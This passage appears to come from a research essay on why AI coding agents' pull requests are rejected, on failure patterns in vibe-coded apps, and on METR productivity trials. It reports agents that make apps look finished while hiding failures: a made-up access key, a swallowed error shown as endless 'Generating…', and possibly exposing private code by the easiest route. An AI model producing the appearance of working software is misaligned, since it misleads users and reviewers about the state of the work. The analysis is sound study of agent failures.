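| Visible technical failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer saying that the change doesn't work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Something in the process, such as a duplicate, a better alternative or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

The researchers rightly conclude that rejections overstate how often agents fail, but some of the 117 unexplained rejections may also have been technical failures. Among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, 53 per cent were technical failures.

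Other studies found that reviewers explained rejections even less often. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 59 of 92 rejected pull requests had no comment explaining the decision. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests by agents and humans, and 67.9 per cent lacked clear feedback from a reviewer. Reviewers rejected some of the agents' pull requests, but none of the humans', because they distrusted AI-generated code.

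Many of the known reasons for rejecting agents' bug fixes don't show whether the agent lacked skill or had the wrong goal. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 17.3 per cent of rejected bug fixes to inactivity. In 23 cases the problem was with the agent's provider, such as the user reaching a limit on requests.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 600 rejected pull requests. Reviewers had abandoned 38 per cent of them, and 22 per cent had problems in the code. Only 2 per cent were put down to "misalignment" or licence problems, but this is not evidence against the wrong-target view. The "misalignment" category includes both agents that don't follow a reviewer's instructions and agents that misunderstand them, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. It also applies only after a reviewer has replied, and many of the pull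 requests never got a reply.

Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28, a reviewer added changes directly. Reviewers commonly stepped in over missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks or the project's conventions rather than the main function. At least in the first group, the agents evidently had the skill to correct what the reviewer pointed out, though a reviewer's comment can also supply knowledge that an agent lacked.

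### Nine failures in finished apps

Many users of coding agents, unlike maintainers, never read the code. Building software this way, by describing what one wants, is called *vibe coding*. In January 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, described nine patterns of failure in vibe-coded programs. Its researchers had built more than 15 applications step by step with five tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They recorded every failure they noticed, from small display errors to crashes, and sorted the hundreds of cases into the nine patterns. They ran the tests in November 2025, and both Claude and Cline used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

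The table gives an example of each pattern. The last column is not the researchers' own but shows which explanation fits the example best.

| Pattern | Example | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layout | A calendar shows its days in one vertical line instead of a grid | Inability |
| Lost track of the app's state | Dragging a task down a to-do list leaves the list in the wrong order | Inability |
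| Wrong business rule | A 10% discount on orders over $40 applies only to single items over $40 | Inability |
| Wrong use of data | The program looks up a ticket with the wrong one of its two ID numbers | Inability |
| Faulty link to an outside service | The agent uses a made-up access key, and the app shows a stock sentence instead of a summary | Wrong target |
| Hidden errors | A summary fails, but the screen says "Generating…" forever | Wrong target |
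| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same set-up code | Wrong target |
| Security holes | Ordinary users get answers drawn from administrators' private code | Undecidable |
| Poor grasp of the code base | The agent writes a standard algorithm by hand instead of using an existing library | Undecidable |

Anyone who uses the app can see the mistakes in the first four examples, so they don't even make the work look finished. If the user stated the discount as clearly as the table does, the agent misread a plain rule. The calendar differs slightly because the agents couldn't see the screen. A human arranging a page blindfolded would make similar mistakes, and a tool that shows the agent its page might be enough to prevent them.

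The hidden error is different because the agent had written code to catch it. It had foreseen that the summary might fail, and showing the user a message would have taken one more line. The made-up key is similar, since the agent could have asked for a real one. In both cases the app seems to work, which fits Greenblatt's account of apparent success. The evidence on repeated code is weaker, because asking for cleaner code only partly solved the problem in SlopCodeBench.

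Either a lack of skill or a wrong goal could explain the last two patterns. An agent that exposes private code may not understand who is allowed to see what, or it may know and take the easiest route to an answer. Asking the model in a fresh conversation whether ordinary users should see that code could help tell which. The pattern about the code base combines different faults. Writing the algorithm by hand takes skill, though the agent may not have known that the library existed. But the researchers also saw agents edit the wrong part of a program or forget to update some parts. These mistakes became more common as the number of files grew, which looks like a lack of skill.

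The researchers don't report how often each pattern occurred, so having four rows for inability and three for a wrong target doesn't mean that inability is more common. They also didn't test the labels in the last column by retrying the failed requests with more detail.

### Does the work get done faster?

If developers have to repair much of what agents write, agents should save them less time. In a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). METR says the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions makes this result slightly less surprising.

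METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18 per cent less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new participants needed 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, so the times being compared aren't always for equally good work.

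Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Much of the extra code may need repair, or the code may be fine but people can't review it fast enough, which is the bottleneck Cherny describes at Anthropic. Even if repairs explain the gap, total output can't show whether the agents lacked skill or aimed at the wrong goal, because repairs take up developers' time in either case.
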